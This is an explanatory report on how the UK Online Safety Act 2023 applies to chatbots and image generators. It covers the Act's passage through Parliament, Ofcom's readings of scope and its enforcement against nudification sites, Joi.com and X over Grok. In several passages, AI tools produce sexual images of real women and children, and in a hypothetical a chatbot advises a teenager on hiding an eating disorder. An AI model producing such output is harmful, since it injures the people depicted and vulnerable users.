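# The Online Safety Act 2023 and how it applies to generative AI services

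## What is the Online Safety Act, and how did it become law?

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on the safety of online services. It puts duties on the companies that run those services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them. The duties concern a company's systems, so Ofcom checks whether the company has assessed the risks on its service and has working arrangements for reducing them. It does not decide whether a particular message or picture should come down.

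The Act places duties on providers of three types of service. A user-to-user service lets users encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared, such as a social network, forum, dating app or messaging app. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. A Part 5 service, named after the part of the Act that covers it, is one whose provider itself publishes or displays pornographic images, video or audio. The Act has no separate category for generative AI, so the company behind a chatbot or image generator has duties only if its product fits one of these descriptions. The Act also covers companies outside the UK if they have many UK users, target the UK market, or run a service that people in the UK can access and that poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

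### Duties, penalties and start dates

The provider of a user-to-user or search service must first carry out a risk assessment of how likely people are to encounter illegal content on the service and how features such as recommendation algorithms affect that likelihood. It must then act on the findings. The Act's schedules list priority offences, for which a service must work to prevent illegal content as well as take it down. The government's April 2025 explainer, *Online Safety Act*, lists terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, extreme pornography and intimate image abuse, such as sharing sexual images of a person without consent, among these offences. For other offences with an individual victim, a platform must remove the content once a user flags it or the company learns of it in another way.

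Services that children are likely to use have further duties, which also cover legal material. The provider must first assess whether children can and do use the service, then assess the risks to them. It must keep children of every age away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It has a looser duty for bullying, hateful abuse, serious violence and dangerous stunts, where the protection must suit the child's age. To keep children from pornography, the Act requires Part 5 services and user-to-user services that allow pornography to use highly effective age assurance, meaning a check that is very good at telling a child from an adult.

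Providers must also give people an easy way to report illegal or harmful content and to complain, including about the removal of their own posts. They must weigh users' freedom of expression and privacy when they design safety measures. The largest platforms have extra duties, including applying their own terms of service consistently and offering adults tools to filter some kinds of legal content. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that explain what a company can do to comply, and it expects less of a small, low-risk site than of a global platform.

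A company that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face prosecution if they fail to ensure the company answers Ofcom's information requests, or if they are at fault when it ignores certain enforcement notices about children's safety. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a site, which can cut off its income and its UK audience.

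Most of this took more than a year to come into force, because Ofcom had to write and consult on its codes and guidance first. The Act's new criminal offences for individuals, such as sending unwanted images of genitals, began on 31 January 2024. The age-check duty on Part 5 services began on 17 January 2025. Companies had until 16 March 2025 to finish their illegal content risk assessments, and Ofcom could enforce the illegal content duties from the next day. Services likely to attract children had until 24 July 2025 to finish their children's risk assessments, and the duties to protect children took effect on 25 July.

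### From white paper to Royal Assent

The Act grew out of the Online Harms White Paper, which the government published in April 2019. At the time, platforms were mostly not liable for a particular piece of unlawful content until they knew about it. The white paper proposed a statutory duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps to keep users safe, and a regulator to write codes of practice and punish failures. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant, had done much to popularise the idea. They compared a social network to a public building or a workplace, whose owner has to look after the people inside without supervising everything they say.

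The white paper's proposals covered companies that let users share or discover user-generated content, or interact with one another. Sharing and interaction became the basis for the Act's user-to-user services, and discovery became the basis for its search services. The government responded to its consultation in two stages in 2020. In February it said it was inclined to make Ofcom the regulator. In December it confirmed that choice, set out the maximum fines, and proposed that only the largest and riskiest services should have duties about content that was legal but harmful to adults.

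Ministers published a draft Bill in May 2021. It broke the general duty of care into specific duties on risk assessment, safety, complaints and record-keeping. A joint committee of MPs and peers spent the second half of the year examining it. One gap they found was that the draft covered a pornographic site only if users could post or interact there. A company that published its own videos therefore had no duty to keep children out, and a site with user uploads could avoid the law by switching them off. This was awkward because the draft also repealed Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which required commercial pornography sites to check ages. The government had never enforced Part 3, and in October 2019 ministers dropped the scheme and said that the online harms plans would serve the same purpose.

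In December 2021 the joint committee recommended that pornography sites should have a statutory duty to keep children away, whether or not they hosted user-to-user content, according to IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to online safety bill*. In February 2022 Chris Philp, the digital economy minister, announced that the government would bring all commercial pornography sites into the Bill, which it did through Part 5. Part 5 regulates what a company itself publishes, while the rest of the scheme covers what users post or what a search engine finds. This difference became important once peers began to ask about AI.

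The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 17 March 2022. In July, MPs began the Report stage, when the whole House considers amendments, but the government postponed the rest of it until the autumn. Boris Johnson had just announced his resignation as prime minister, and the Conservative Party was choosing a successor. Some candidates disliked the Bill's provisions on speech.

Those provisions, the "legal but harmful" duties, would have made the largest platforms assess the risks to adults from certain kinds of lawful content and state in their terms how they would treat it. Civil liberties groups such as Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group argued that companies facing large fines would delete lawful speech. In November 2022 the government kept the protections for children but replaced the duties concerning adults with what it called a "triple shield", which required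 platforms to remove illegal content, follow their own terms of service, and let adults filter material they did not want to see.

The late change also meant that platforms no longer had to assess harms to adults beyond illegal content. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, thought that ministers had removed this requirement by accident. The government partly reversed the removal in July 2023, when the minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, proposed that the largest platforms should assess how often the content covered by the filtering tools appeared. He said the government had originally removed the requirement because of concerns about freedom of expression, according to *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates involving the Department for Digital*, Parallel Parliament's collection of transcripts from Hansard, the official record of debates.

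MPs passed the Bill in January 2023, after a threatened rebellion by Conservative backbenchers won another concession. Carnegie UK's *More Crimes* describes how an amendment from Bill Cash and Miriam Cates led the government to promise criminal liability for senior managers who knowingly let a company ignore its duties to children. The House of Lords held its second reading debate on 1 February, examined the Bill line by line from April to June, and completed Report stage in July. At Report stage, a government amendment made the age checks stricter. Earlier drafts had given age verification as an example of a possible measure, but the amendment required a check that was "highly effective at correctly determining" whether a user was a child. In September Parkinson told peers that Ofcom would not order the scanning of encrypted messages until that was technically feasible, which eased a long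 dispute with messaging companies. The Bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023.

### What Parliament said about AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the Bill's central definitions were a year and a half old. In 2022 ministers had faced questions about the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset. Woods and Antoniou (2023), in *The Metaverse and Machine Generated Content*, an analysis for the charity Carnegie UK, cite an earlier assurance from Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State who introduced the Bill, that it covered these worlds. At the Lords second reading, Lord Sarfraz, a Conservative, widened the discussion to emerging technologies in general.

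A week after that debate, a member of the Lords asked directly, in a written question, whether the Bill covered "predictive text engines" such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also asked how the government would hold the companies responsible if it did not, when children or vulnerable people were likely to use the chatbots. Parkinson replied on 17 February 2023 that the Bill was technology-neutral and would apply to AI bots that interacted with user-generated content, as on Twitter, and to search services with AI features. He did not say whether it would apply when one person typed a question into ChatGPT and read the reply alone, which was how most people used it, and he did not answer the second part of the question.

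A technology-neutral law describes what people can do on a service, not the technology behind it. The Bill defined a user-to-user service by whether one user could encounter another user's content, and the definition did not mention social media, virtual reality or language models. Parkinson argued that a list of named technologies would become outdated, whereas any new service that let users interact would fall under the duties on the day it opened. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat and former Facebook policy director, thought this a better start than most laws of the kind had, though he wanted to test it on hard cases. The definition still depends on who is talking to whom, which limits it when a person is talking only to a chatbot.

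Peers came to the hard cases on 25 May 2023. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (9th Day)* (2023), Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, moved Amendment 125 on behalf of Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online and was away that day. The amendment would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated in any of four situations:

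- its creation or use involved interacting with user-generated content;
- it took the form or identity of a user;
- it was illegal or of a kind harmful to children;
- a user had helped to produce it with a prompt or other instruction, "however minimal".

The last of these would have reached nearly everything a generative model produces, since somebody nearly always prompts it.

Harding cited evidence from a specialist police unit, whose officers had shown parliamentarians that offenders could use software to turn a photograph of a child they knew, such as a neighbour's child, into realistic abuse images or a virtual-reality scene. She asked Parkinson for an explanation clear enough for a future court to rely on. She also asked whether a person or an automated process making such material at scale, with no user-to-user function, would be out of scope. Her amendment could not settle this second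 question, because it changed the definition of content but not the separate definition of a user-to-user service.

Baroness Fox of Buckley, who sits without a party, opposed the amendment. She argued that if AI output counted as user-generated content, only large technology companies could afford the lawyers and engineers needed to manage the liability, and British users might lose access to new tools. She pointed out that people in the European Union could not use Bard at the time. She also asked why the Bill needed extra words for the metaverse if users already interacted there.

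Parkinson's reply is the fullest account the government gave of how the Bill would treat AI. He said the duties would cover ChatGPT text that a user posted on a regulated service, as well as malicious bots that abused people on social media. Search services with AI features would have the search duties. Bots controlled by the service's own provider were out of scope, and he gave the example of a customer service chatbot, which he called low risk. He said that these answers met the intention of Amendment 125. They largely did for shared content, but he gave Harding no direct answer about services with no user-to-user function, and his exclusion of provider-controlled bots suggested that these services would be out of scope, as she feared. His example also made the exclusion look narrower than it was, because ChatGPT is also a bot under its provider's control. Harding said that she did not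 understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots, and worried that the exclusion would also cover others. She withdrew the amendment so that talks could continue before Report stage.

Other peers were more concerned with who was to blame when a bot posted something illegal. The Bill required platforms to consider the conduct and intent of the person who could be assumed to control the bot. Allan described a case where neither the user nor the developer had intended the system's output, so no controlling mind was behind the offence. Knight, who had asked ChatGPT to write him a Twitter bot and received the code with instructions, proposed adding the bot's owner to the test. Parkinson thought the existing wording was sufficient, because a platform could usually infer intent from the circumstances even without knowing who controlled the bot. Knight then asked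 about a bot that was out of control, and Parkinson offered to work through examples with him in private.

The government took a firmer position on sexual images, because criminal law already covered much of this area. AI-made images of child abuse were illegal in the UK, and platforms would have to treat them as they would photographs. For images of adults, Parkinson promised a new offence that would include deepfakes. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023) makes it an offence to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. A companion amendment extended "photograph" to altered images. The offence covered sharing such an image or threatening to share it, but not making one and keeping it.

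A separate probing amendment, which peers table to start a discussion, dealt with labelling machine-generated content. UK Parliament's *Amendment to be Moved in Committee of the Whole House* (2023), dated 19 June, would have given ministers six months to publish draft legislation requiring services to identify this content and tell users about it. The Act does not include this requirement.

At Report stage on 6 July 2023, the government replaced "bot" with "bot or other automated tool" in several places. Allan welcomed this in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *134 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media*, because "bot" was a word from the Twitter of the 2010s that people might soon stop using. Another government amendment made it clear that user-generated content could come from bots. A third dealt with "provider content", the material that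 a company publishes on its own service. Sites where users can only comment on or react to provider content are exempt from the Part 3 duties, as an online shop with customer reviews may be. The amendment, one of the few changes made with generative AI in mind, confirmed that this exemption covers content from an automated tool that the provider makes available on the service. Its explanatory note gave a generative AI bot as the example. Similar wording in Part 5 instead brought pornography from a provider's AI tool under the age-check duty.

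The Bishop of Oxford asked that day whether the Bill was now ready for further advances like those of the past year. Parkinson answered that the changes "certainly help", according to Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), and that the subject would need constant scrutiny. The Bill already required ministers to review the scheme between two and five years after it came into effect. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, supported the new wording but gave notice of an amendment about users who interact with a provider's automated creation as though it were another person. He said the government had evidently thought about this for pornography, but there could still be a problem in Part 3.

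Later in the Report stage, Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, an independent peer and a doctor, returned to the point and asked what would happen if harmful content came from a machine rather than a user. Parkinson replied that, except for pornography, the Bill did not regulate what providers themselves published, because they were already liable for it and the criminal law was the right way to deal with anything illegal. A few weeks earlier, Woods and Antoniou had identified two problems with that position. First, many crimes require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to show when a system produces the content automatically. Second, they could not easily see how anyone would hold the provider accountable for content that is harmful to a child but breaks no criminal law.

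## Which chatbots and AI generators does the Act cover?

Whether the Act applies to an AI product depends on what people can do with it, so two companies can build on the same model and one may have many duties while the other has none. The *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the tests in a handful of sections.

### The definitions

Under section 3, a service is user-to-user if it lets users share content with one another, whether or not anyone does so and however little of its content comes from users. A chatbot app therefore becomes a user-to-user service when it adds a feature for showing conversations to other users, even if nearly everyone still uses it alone.

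The safety duties concern user-generated content, so they do not cover everything on the app. Section 55 defines this content as anything a user generates, uploads or shares that another user may encounter by means of the service. It includes content made with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", so a picture from an image generator counts, as a photograph does, once others can see it. Section 55 also treats a bot as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. An independent developer's bot that replies to posts on a social network would meet both conditions.

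A service that includes a search engine is a search service, but under section 229, a tool that searches just one website or database is not a search engine. The definition therefore covers a general assistant that looks things up across the web, but not a shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue. The duties apply to search content, which section 57 defines as what people may encounter in search results or by interacting with them, for example by clicking a link. Paid advertisements and recognised news publishers' own pages are exempt. People can search by typing, speaking or submitting an image, so a question to a chatbot can be a search request.

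Part 5 applies to pornography that the provider itself publishes, including through an AI tool on its service. Section 79 includes content that such a tool generates from a user's prompt and that only that user sees, "no matter for how short a time". No other duty in the Act covers what a model makes for one person without searching the web. Section 79 excludes text-only material, paid advertisements, pornography in search results, and pornography that counts as user-generated content, which comes under the user-to-user duties instead.

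The operator of an image generator cannot avoid Part 5 by arguing that the user wrote the prompt. For a service that is neither user-to-user nor search, section 226 defines the provider as whoever controls what the service publishes or displays, and it treats anyone who makes a generating tool available on the service as controlling the tool's output. The provider therefore seems to be the company running the site. A developer that only supplies the underlying model to other companies appears to have no duties, and a model that someone downloads and runs offline is probably outside the Act too, because the Act regulates services that people reach through the internet.

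To be covered, all these services must also have a link with the UK. Under section 4, a user-to-user or search service has one if it has many UK users, targets the UK market or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Under section 80, only the first two tests apply to Part 5. An overseas site that generates pornographic images therefore has no age-check duty under Part 5 if it has few UK users and does not target the UK, however harmful its images are.

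### How Ofcom reads them

Ofcom first publicly applied these definitions to chatbots on 8 November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). By then, an American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

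In the letter, Ofcom told companies that a site where users can create chatbots and offer them to other users is a user-to-user service. It also classes a service as user-to-user if it lets several people talk to a chatbot in a group, or lets a user share a chatbot's output with others. Ofcom counts any text, image or video from the user-made chatbots as user-generated content. Its example of a search service was a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. It also said that services with tools that can generate pornographic material need highly effective age assurance.

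A year after the letter, which concentrated on what the Act covered, Ofcom's public explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) described what the Act does not cover. A chatbot is unregulated if it meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

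Ofcom (2026) repeated this test in a statement on 3 February 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexual images of real people on the social network X. It added that even when a chatbot is in scope, images and videos it creates without searching the internet are generally out of scope unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, but it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

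Ofcom's shorthand is slightly broader than the Act on pornography. It covers tools that can generate pornographic content, whereas section 80 applies when a service publishes or displays it. The difference matters for a general image generator whose filters block nearly all sexual requests but sometimes fail. Section 81 requires that children are "not normally able" to encounter the content, which suggests that a rare failure need not put a company in breach. The section does not specify how rare it has to be.

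### One chatbot in four versions

A company has no duties under the Act for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and answers in text from its model alone, even if the app has many users in the UK and some are teenagers. This is true even if a 15-year-old asks the chatbot how to hide an eating disorder and it gives advice. The Act does not require the company to assess the risk, check the user's age or offer a way to complain, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

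If the company adds live web search, it becomes the provider of a search service. Section 26 requires it to assess the risk of people encountering illegal search content. If children are likely to use the service, section 29 also requires it to minimise the risk of their encountering harmful search content, including through the design of the search engine. If the 15-year-old asks the same question and the chatbot returns a page from a forum that promotes eating disorders, the duties apply to that page because it is search content. If the chatbot gives the advice from its model without searching, the reply is still unregulated.

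Suppose the company adds a group chat instead. The app is now a user-to-user service, and the duties cover both the members' messages and the chatbot replies they obtain in the group chat. The company must assess the risks, work to prevent priority offences, take down illegal content and protect children. Adding a public library of user-made characters would also make the app a user-to-user service. If another user has created a character that encourages starvation, Ofcom treats the character's replies to the 15-year-old as user-generated content in its letter. The duties still don't cover the replies the 15-year-old gets when talking alone to the company's own assistant.

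In the last version, the chatbot has no search or sharing but can make pornographic images. Part 5 applies to these images, and would also apply to pornographic video or audio. The company must use highly effective age assurance, keep a written record of its method and of how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. These duties are only about keeping children out, so Part 5 does not require the company to stop an adult from making a fake nude of a colleague. The chatbot's advice on eating disorders is as unregulated as in the simplest version.

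A company can add all of these features to one app. The company then has the duties of each type of service, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, but each set of duties applies only to its own kind of content.

### Common types of AI service

Products often mix these features, so the classifications below depend on the features described. Ofcom has already applied Part 5 to some of these products. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, mentions a fine for a nudification site without robust age checks and an investigation into Novi Ltd over Joi.com, an AI companion service.

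| Service | Duties that apply | Output covered | Output not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app: one user, text only, no search | None | None | All of it. Pornographic images or audio would bring in Part 5 |
| Character platform with a public library | User-to-user | Replies from characters that users have made for others | Private chats with the company's own characters, unless they produce pornographic images, video or audio |
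| Image generator with a public gallery | User-to-user; Part 5 for private pornographic images | Images in the gallery; private pornographic images | Other images that only their maker can see |
| Nudification site: one user uploads a photograph and receives a fake nude | Part 5, if the result is pornographic | The generated image, but only for age checks | The harm to the person in the picture |
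| Grok on X | User-to-user | Text and images that appear in posts and replies on X | Private exchanges with Grok that do not involve search, sharing or pornographic images |
| Standalone Grok | Part 5 if it generates pornographic images; search duties if it searches the web | Pornographic images; search content | Other text and images for a single user |

The rows for Grok show that the duties depend much more on where an image is made and shared than on the model that makes it. If someone asks Grok on X for a sexual image of a real woman and it appears in a public reply, X has duties to assess and reduce the risk of such images and to take down illegal ones. If the same person makes the same image on the standalone Grok service and keeps it there, the only duty that might apply concerns children's access to pornography.

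### Is a platform's own bot a user?

A bot that the provider controls, or that someone else controls on its behalf, is not a user under section 55. This probably includes Grok on X, since xAI and X belong to the same corporate group. The duties may still cover what Grok posts, because section 55 has a separate rule about tools that a user applies. When a person tells Grok to alter a photograph in a public reply, that person has applied the tool, and other users can see the result.

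The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* reads the section this way, stating that the test is whether the user applies the tool and that control of the tool is irrelevant. One objection is that the same image could also meet section 55's description of "provider content", which covers material from an automated tool that the provider makes available. However, the section adds that user-generated content is not to be regarded as provider content, so the user-to-user duties would still apply to the image.

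The gap is for bots that act without a user's request. If a platform's own bot joins a group chat and offers unprompted advice, no user has applied it, and the bot itself is not a user. Its messages therefore seem to be provider content, which the user-to-user duties do not cover. Such a bot is similar to the customer service bot that Parkinson described to peers, but it could do more harm in a teenagers' group chat.

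On character platforms, one user writes a character's name, personality and instructions, and the company's model generates the replies that other users read. Ofcom treats these replies as user-generated because the character's creator has, in effect, produced them with the platform's tool for someone else to read. This reading is reasonable, but a company could argue that it controls the model and that the creator never saw the conversation. Ofcom's reading also makes protection depend on who wrote the character. If a teenager talked to two almost identical characters on one site, one written by another user and one by the company, the safety duties would cover only the first. The duties also wouldn't cover a character that its creator keeps private, since no other user encounters it.

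It is also unclear when a private image becomes user-generated. Under the Act, the test is whether another user "may" encounter it. The main text of Ofcom's February statement refers to images that users *can* share, but a note to the same statement refers to content that users *have* shared with each other. If an app has a share button, the first description could cover every image made in the app, and the second only those that people send. The share button certainly makes the app a user-to-user service, but it is unclear whether the duties apply to an image nobody has shared.

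### How much of a mixed answer is search content?

Section 57 defines search results as content that a service presents "by operation of the search engine" in response to a user's search request. This definition is easy to apply to a page of links, but a chatbot with web access may instead read several pages and write a paragraph that combines their content with what its model learned in training.

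Search content could mean only the links, the quotations and perhaps the sentences that summarise a page, or it could mean the whole answer. Section 226 gives some support to the wider reading, since it describes a search engine's operations as including those that "generate responses" to search requests. The wider reading is also more practical, because neither the user nor the company can easily tell which parts of a sentence came from a website. Ofcom does not choose between the two readings in its letter, explainer or February statement.

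Even the wider reading covers only answers for which the chatbot has searched. Many assistants search for some questions and answer others from the model alone, and the user may not notice which has happened. The same question could therefore produce a regulated answer one time and an unregulated one the next. Answers to follow-up questions are harder to classify. If a user asks the chatbot to expand on a search result, the new text might count as content the user encountered by interacting with that result, which section 57 includes, or it might equally count as new output from the model.

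A chatbot company that buys its search results from another firm might also argue that it does not run a search engine. Section 229 gives this argument some support, because a search engine does not count as part of a service if the person who controls the engine controls no other part of the service. But the argument looks weak if the chatbot company runs the feature that takes the question and writes the reply, because section 226 identifies the provider of a search service by its control over these operations.

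### Why does sexual text chat escape Part 5?

Section 236 of the Act defines pornographic content as any content, including written messages, that it is reasonable to assume someone produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. However, section 79 exempts text-only material from the Part 5 duty to check users' ages, even if emojis or a non-pornographic GIF accompany the text. A companion app that holds sexually explicit conversations in writing therefore has no such duty, even if a child is using it.

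The exclusion does not cover speech. If the app reads the same conversation aloud, the audio can fall under Part 5, since Ofcom's explainer confirms that Part 5 covers pornographic audio. A pornographic picture in the chat would also require an age check, but the company could require the check only for the picture and leave the written conversation open to everyone.

### AI services on the July 2026 register

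Ofcom keeps a register of the largest services, which have extra duties on matters such as transparency and fraudulent advertising. It published the first version on 10 July 2026, according to *OSA categorisation*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* describes two of its entries as AI search assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT Search and Feed Deep Dive, a Meta feature on Facebook. Both are in Category 2A, which covers search engines that are not limited to a particular topic and have more than 7 million monthly UK users.

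The register goes further than Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a November discussion paper on AI search that took no view on whether any particular tool was a regulated search service. Under the register's footnotes, the extra duties apply to the design and operation of each search engine and to its search content. Ofcom states there that it has made no finding that the duties cover the rest of ChatGPT or of Feed Deep Dive, and it gives no method for separating search content from the rest of a mixed answer.

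The July register lists X in Category 1, the category for the largest user-to-user services, but as a social network. It does not list standalone Grok or any companion app or character platform. Their absence does not mean that they are unregulated or low-risk, since the thresholds depend on user numbers and features. Ofcom said in its *FAQs* (2026) that it was still assessing a few services and planned to publish its decision on each registered service in the following months. Providers had one month to appeal, and an appeal suspends the extra duties until the tribunal decides. Many of those duties had not yet begun, because they depend on codes that Ofcom expects to finish by mid-2027.

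Ofcom registered only ChatGPT's search function, but the European Commission designated ChatGPT itself as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

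## What has Ofcom done about AI-made sexual images and nudification tools?

Ofcom can enforce a social network's illegal content duties when a user posts a fake sexual image there. But if the user makes the image on a website and keeps it, Ofcom can usually enforce only the age-check duty. Its case against a nudification tool (software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image) was therefore about children visiting the site, not about the people in the pictures.

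### The age-check cases

In January 2025, when the age-check duty on Part 5 services began, Ofcom started an enforcement programme covering the pornography industry. On 9 May it opened an investigation into Itai Tech Ltd, the company behind the nudification site Undress.cc. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records what followed. Ofcom sent the company a formal demand for information on 24 June, got no answer in time, and added that failure to the investigation. The company supplied the missing information after Ofcom issued provisional findings on 17 September. On 20 November Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for breaching section 81, the age-check duty, and £5,000 for failing to answer the demand on time.

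Itai Tech blocked visitors with UK internet addresses shortly after the investigation opened, and Ofcom (2025) took this into account when it set the fine. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026 but still monitors the site.

The block protects children in the UK from the site, but it does much less to protect the people in the pictures, because someone in another country can still upload a photograph of a British woman. Itai Tech could also have met its duty under section 81 by adding a strong age check and continuing to make fake nudes for adults.

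Ofcom does not always fine a company that blocks UK visitors. On 30 July 2025, five days after the children's safety duties took effect, it opened a case against Duplanto Ltd, which runs the adult site pornhaven.ai. Duplanto blocked UK visitors soon after the duties began, and Ofcom closed the case on 30 March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd's compliance* (2025) explains that the case was no longer an administrative priority. It does not say whether the site's content is AI-made.

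Ofcom (2026) announced its case against Novi Ltd on 15 January. The case concerns Joi.com, an AI companion service on which people chat with invented characters. Ofcom suspects that Novi lacked highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography. According to Ofcom, the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK.

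Ofcom is investigating Novi under section 12, the children's safety duty for user-to-user services, rather than Part 5. It extended its enforcement programme to services with user-generated pornography in July 2025. It also suspects a breach of section 36, which requires providers to keep a written record of their assessment of whether children can and do use the service. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) does not identify the feature that makes Joi.com a user-to-user service. The case was still open in June 2026, with no provisional decision on record.

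### The investigation into X

In late 2025 people began using Grok on X to make fake undressed images of real women and children. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a "deluge" of intimate images on the network. Ofcom was already under pressure over X. PoliticsHome revealed that more than 30 MPs and peers from several parties had written to Ofcom's chief executive in November, asking for an urgent investigation into whether X was meeting its duties.

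Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied in time, and Ofcom reviewed the evidence over the weekend and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom initially investigated whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content, taken suitable steps to keep intimate image abuse and CSAM (child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images) away from users, and removed illegal material quickly once it knew about it. Ofcom also examined whether X had considered users' privacy, assessed the risks to children, and used adequate age checks for pornography.

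One of these duties, especially relevant to AI, requires a company to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Katten understands Ofcom to be investigating whether X failed to do this when it introduced or modified Grok. A breach would concern a decision X made before the images existed, when a company can most easily prevent them, so it would not depend on how fast X took down any particular image.

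By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open to establish what had gone wrong. Other authorities also acted around that time. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, mentions a similar inquiry in California and another by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

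Ofcom's investigation covers X but not the standalone Grok service, which xAI provides. xAI also replied to Ofcom on 9 January, and Ofcom considered xAI's position separately. The illegal content duties do not cover images that people make in private on the standalone service, so Ofcom could consider only xAI's age checks for pornography.

The public can see little of how such a case develops. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, confirmed on 4 February that Ofcom had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI and had not penalised X over its risk assessment. Ofcom refused to say whether X had sent it a risk assessment, because the law bars it from disclosing information about a business obtained through its regulatory work unless the business agrees or an exception applies. Companies must complete the assessment but need to submit it only if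 Ofcom formally asks.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on xAI's Grok platform. xAI would have illegal content duties for those images if other users could view them there.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the X investigation to illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the evidence showed that accounts that had not completed an age check could still reach age-restricted pornography on X, but only under specific conditions. Ofcom said the problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped pursuing the duties on children's risk assessment, children's safety, and complaints about content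 harmful to children. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them if new information appears.

The investigation into X was still open on 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after it began, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. In October, Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must send the company its provisional findings and consider the response before it can impose a fine.

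### Is enforcement too slow?

Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* reported that when the investigation opened, Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said the public and above all the victims "will not accept any delay". Katten describes a wider complaint that regulation will always lag behind the technology if it only responds after harm has occurred, and that it needs to address the design of AI systems earlier.

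Ofcom says its decisions have to survive a challenge. Suzanne Cater, its director of enforcement, promised in January to give the X case the highest priority but said that investigations had to be "legally robust and fairly decided". In August, Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) compared formal investigations to court cases, which are often complex and slow, and added that direct contact with a company can sometimes prevent harm sooner. By Ofcom's count, it investigated more than 100 platforms in the first 18 months of enforcement and fined 10 providers a total of more than £6 million.

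The due process argument is stronger for X than for a small site. Itai Tech's case took just over six months from opening to fine, but it depended on whether one website had an age check. For X, Ofcom has to judge whether a global network's systems were proportionate to the risk, and X has good reason to contest the result because the maximum fine is 10% of its worldwide revenue. Still, Ofcom has spent part of the eleven months on duties it has now set aside. The quick repair of X's age restrictions supports Ofcom's case for direct contact, but without a finding, other companies do not know whether X's earlier arrangements were lawful.

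Ofcom can seek an interim court order restricting a service's payments, advertising or UK access before a case ends. It has described this as a significant intervention because it affects what people in the UK can read and use. A court may grant such an order only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. X changed Grok within three days of the investigation opening, which probably made an order harder to justify.

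### What does the criminal law add?

The police can pursue individuals for the offences that the Online Safety Act created. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse notes that these include sharing an intimate image without consent and threatening to share one, but that they did not cover making a deepfake and keeping it.

The offence of creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, came into force on 6 February 2026, after Ofcom had opened its investigation into X. A person who privately makes a fake nude of a colleague now commits this offence, even if the tool's provider has no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent it.

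Parliament went further in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes new offences aimed at the tools. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images or purported intimate images. Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

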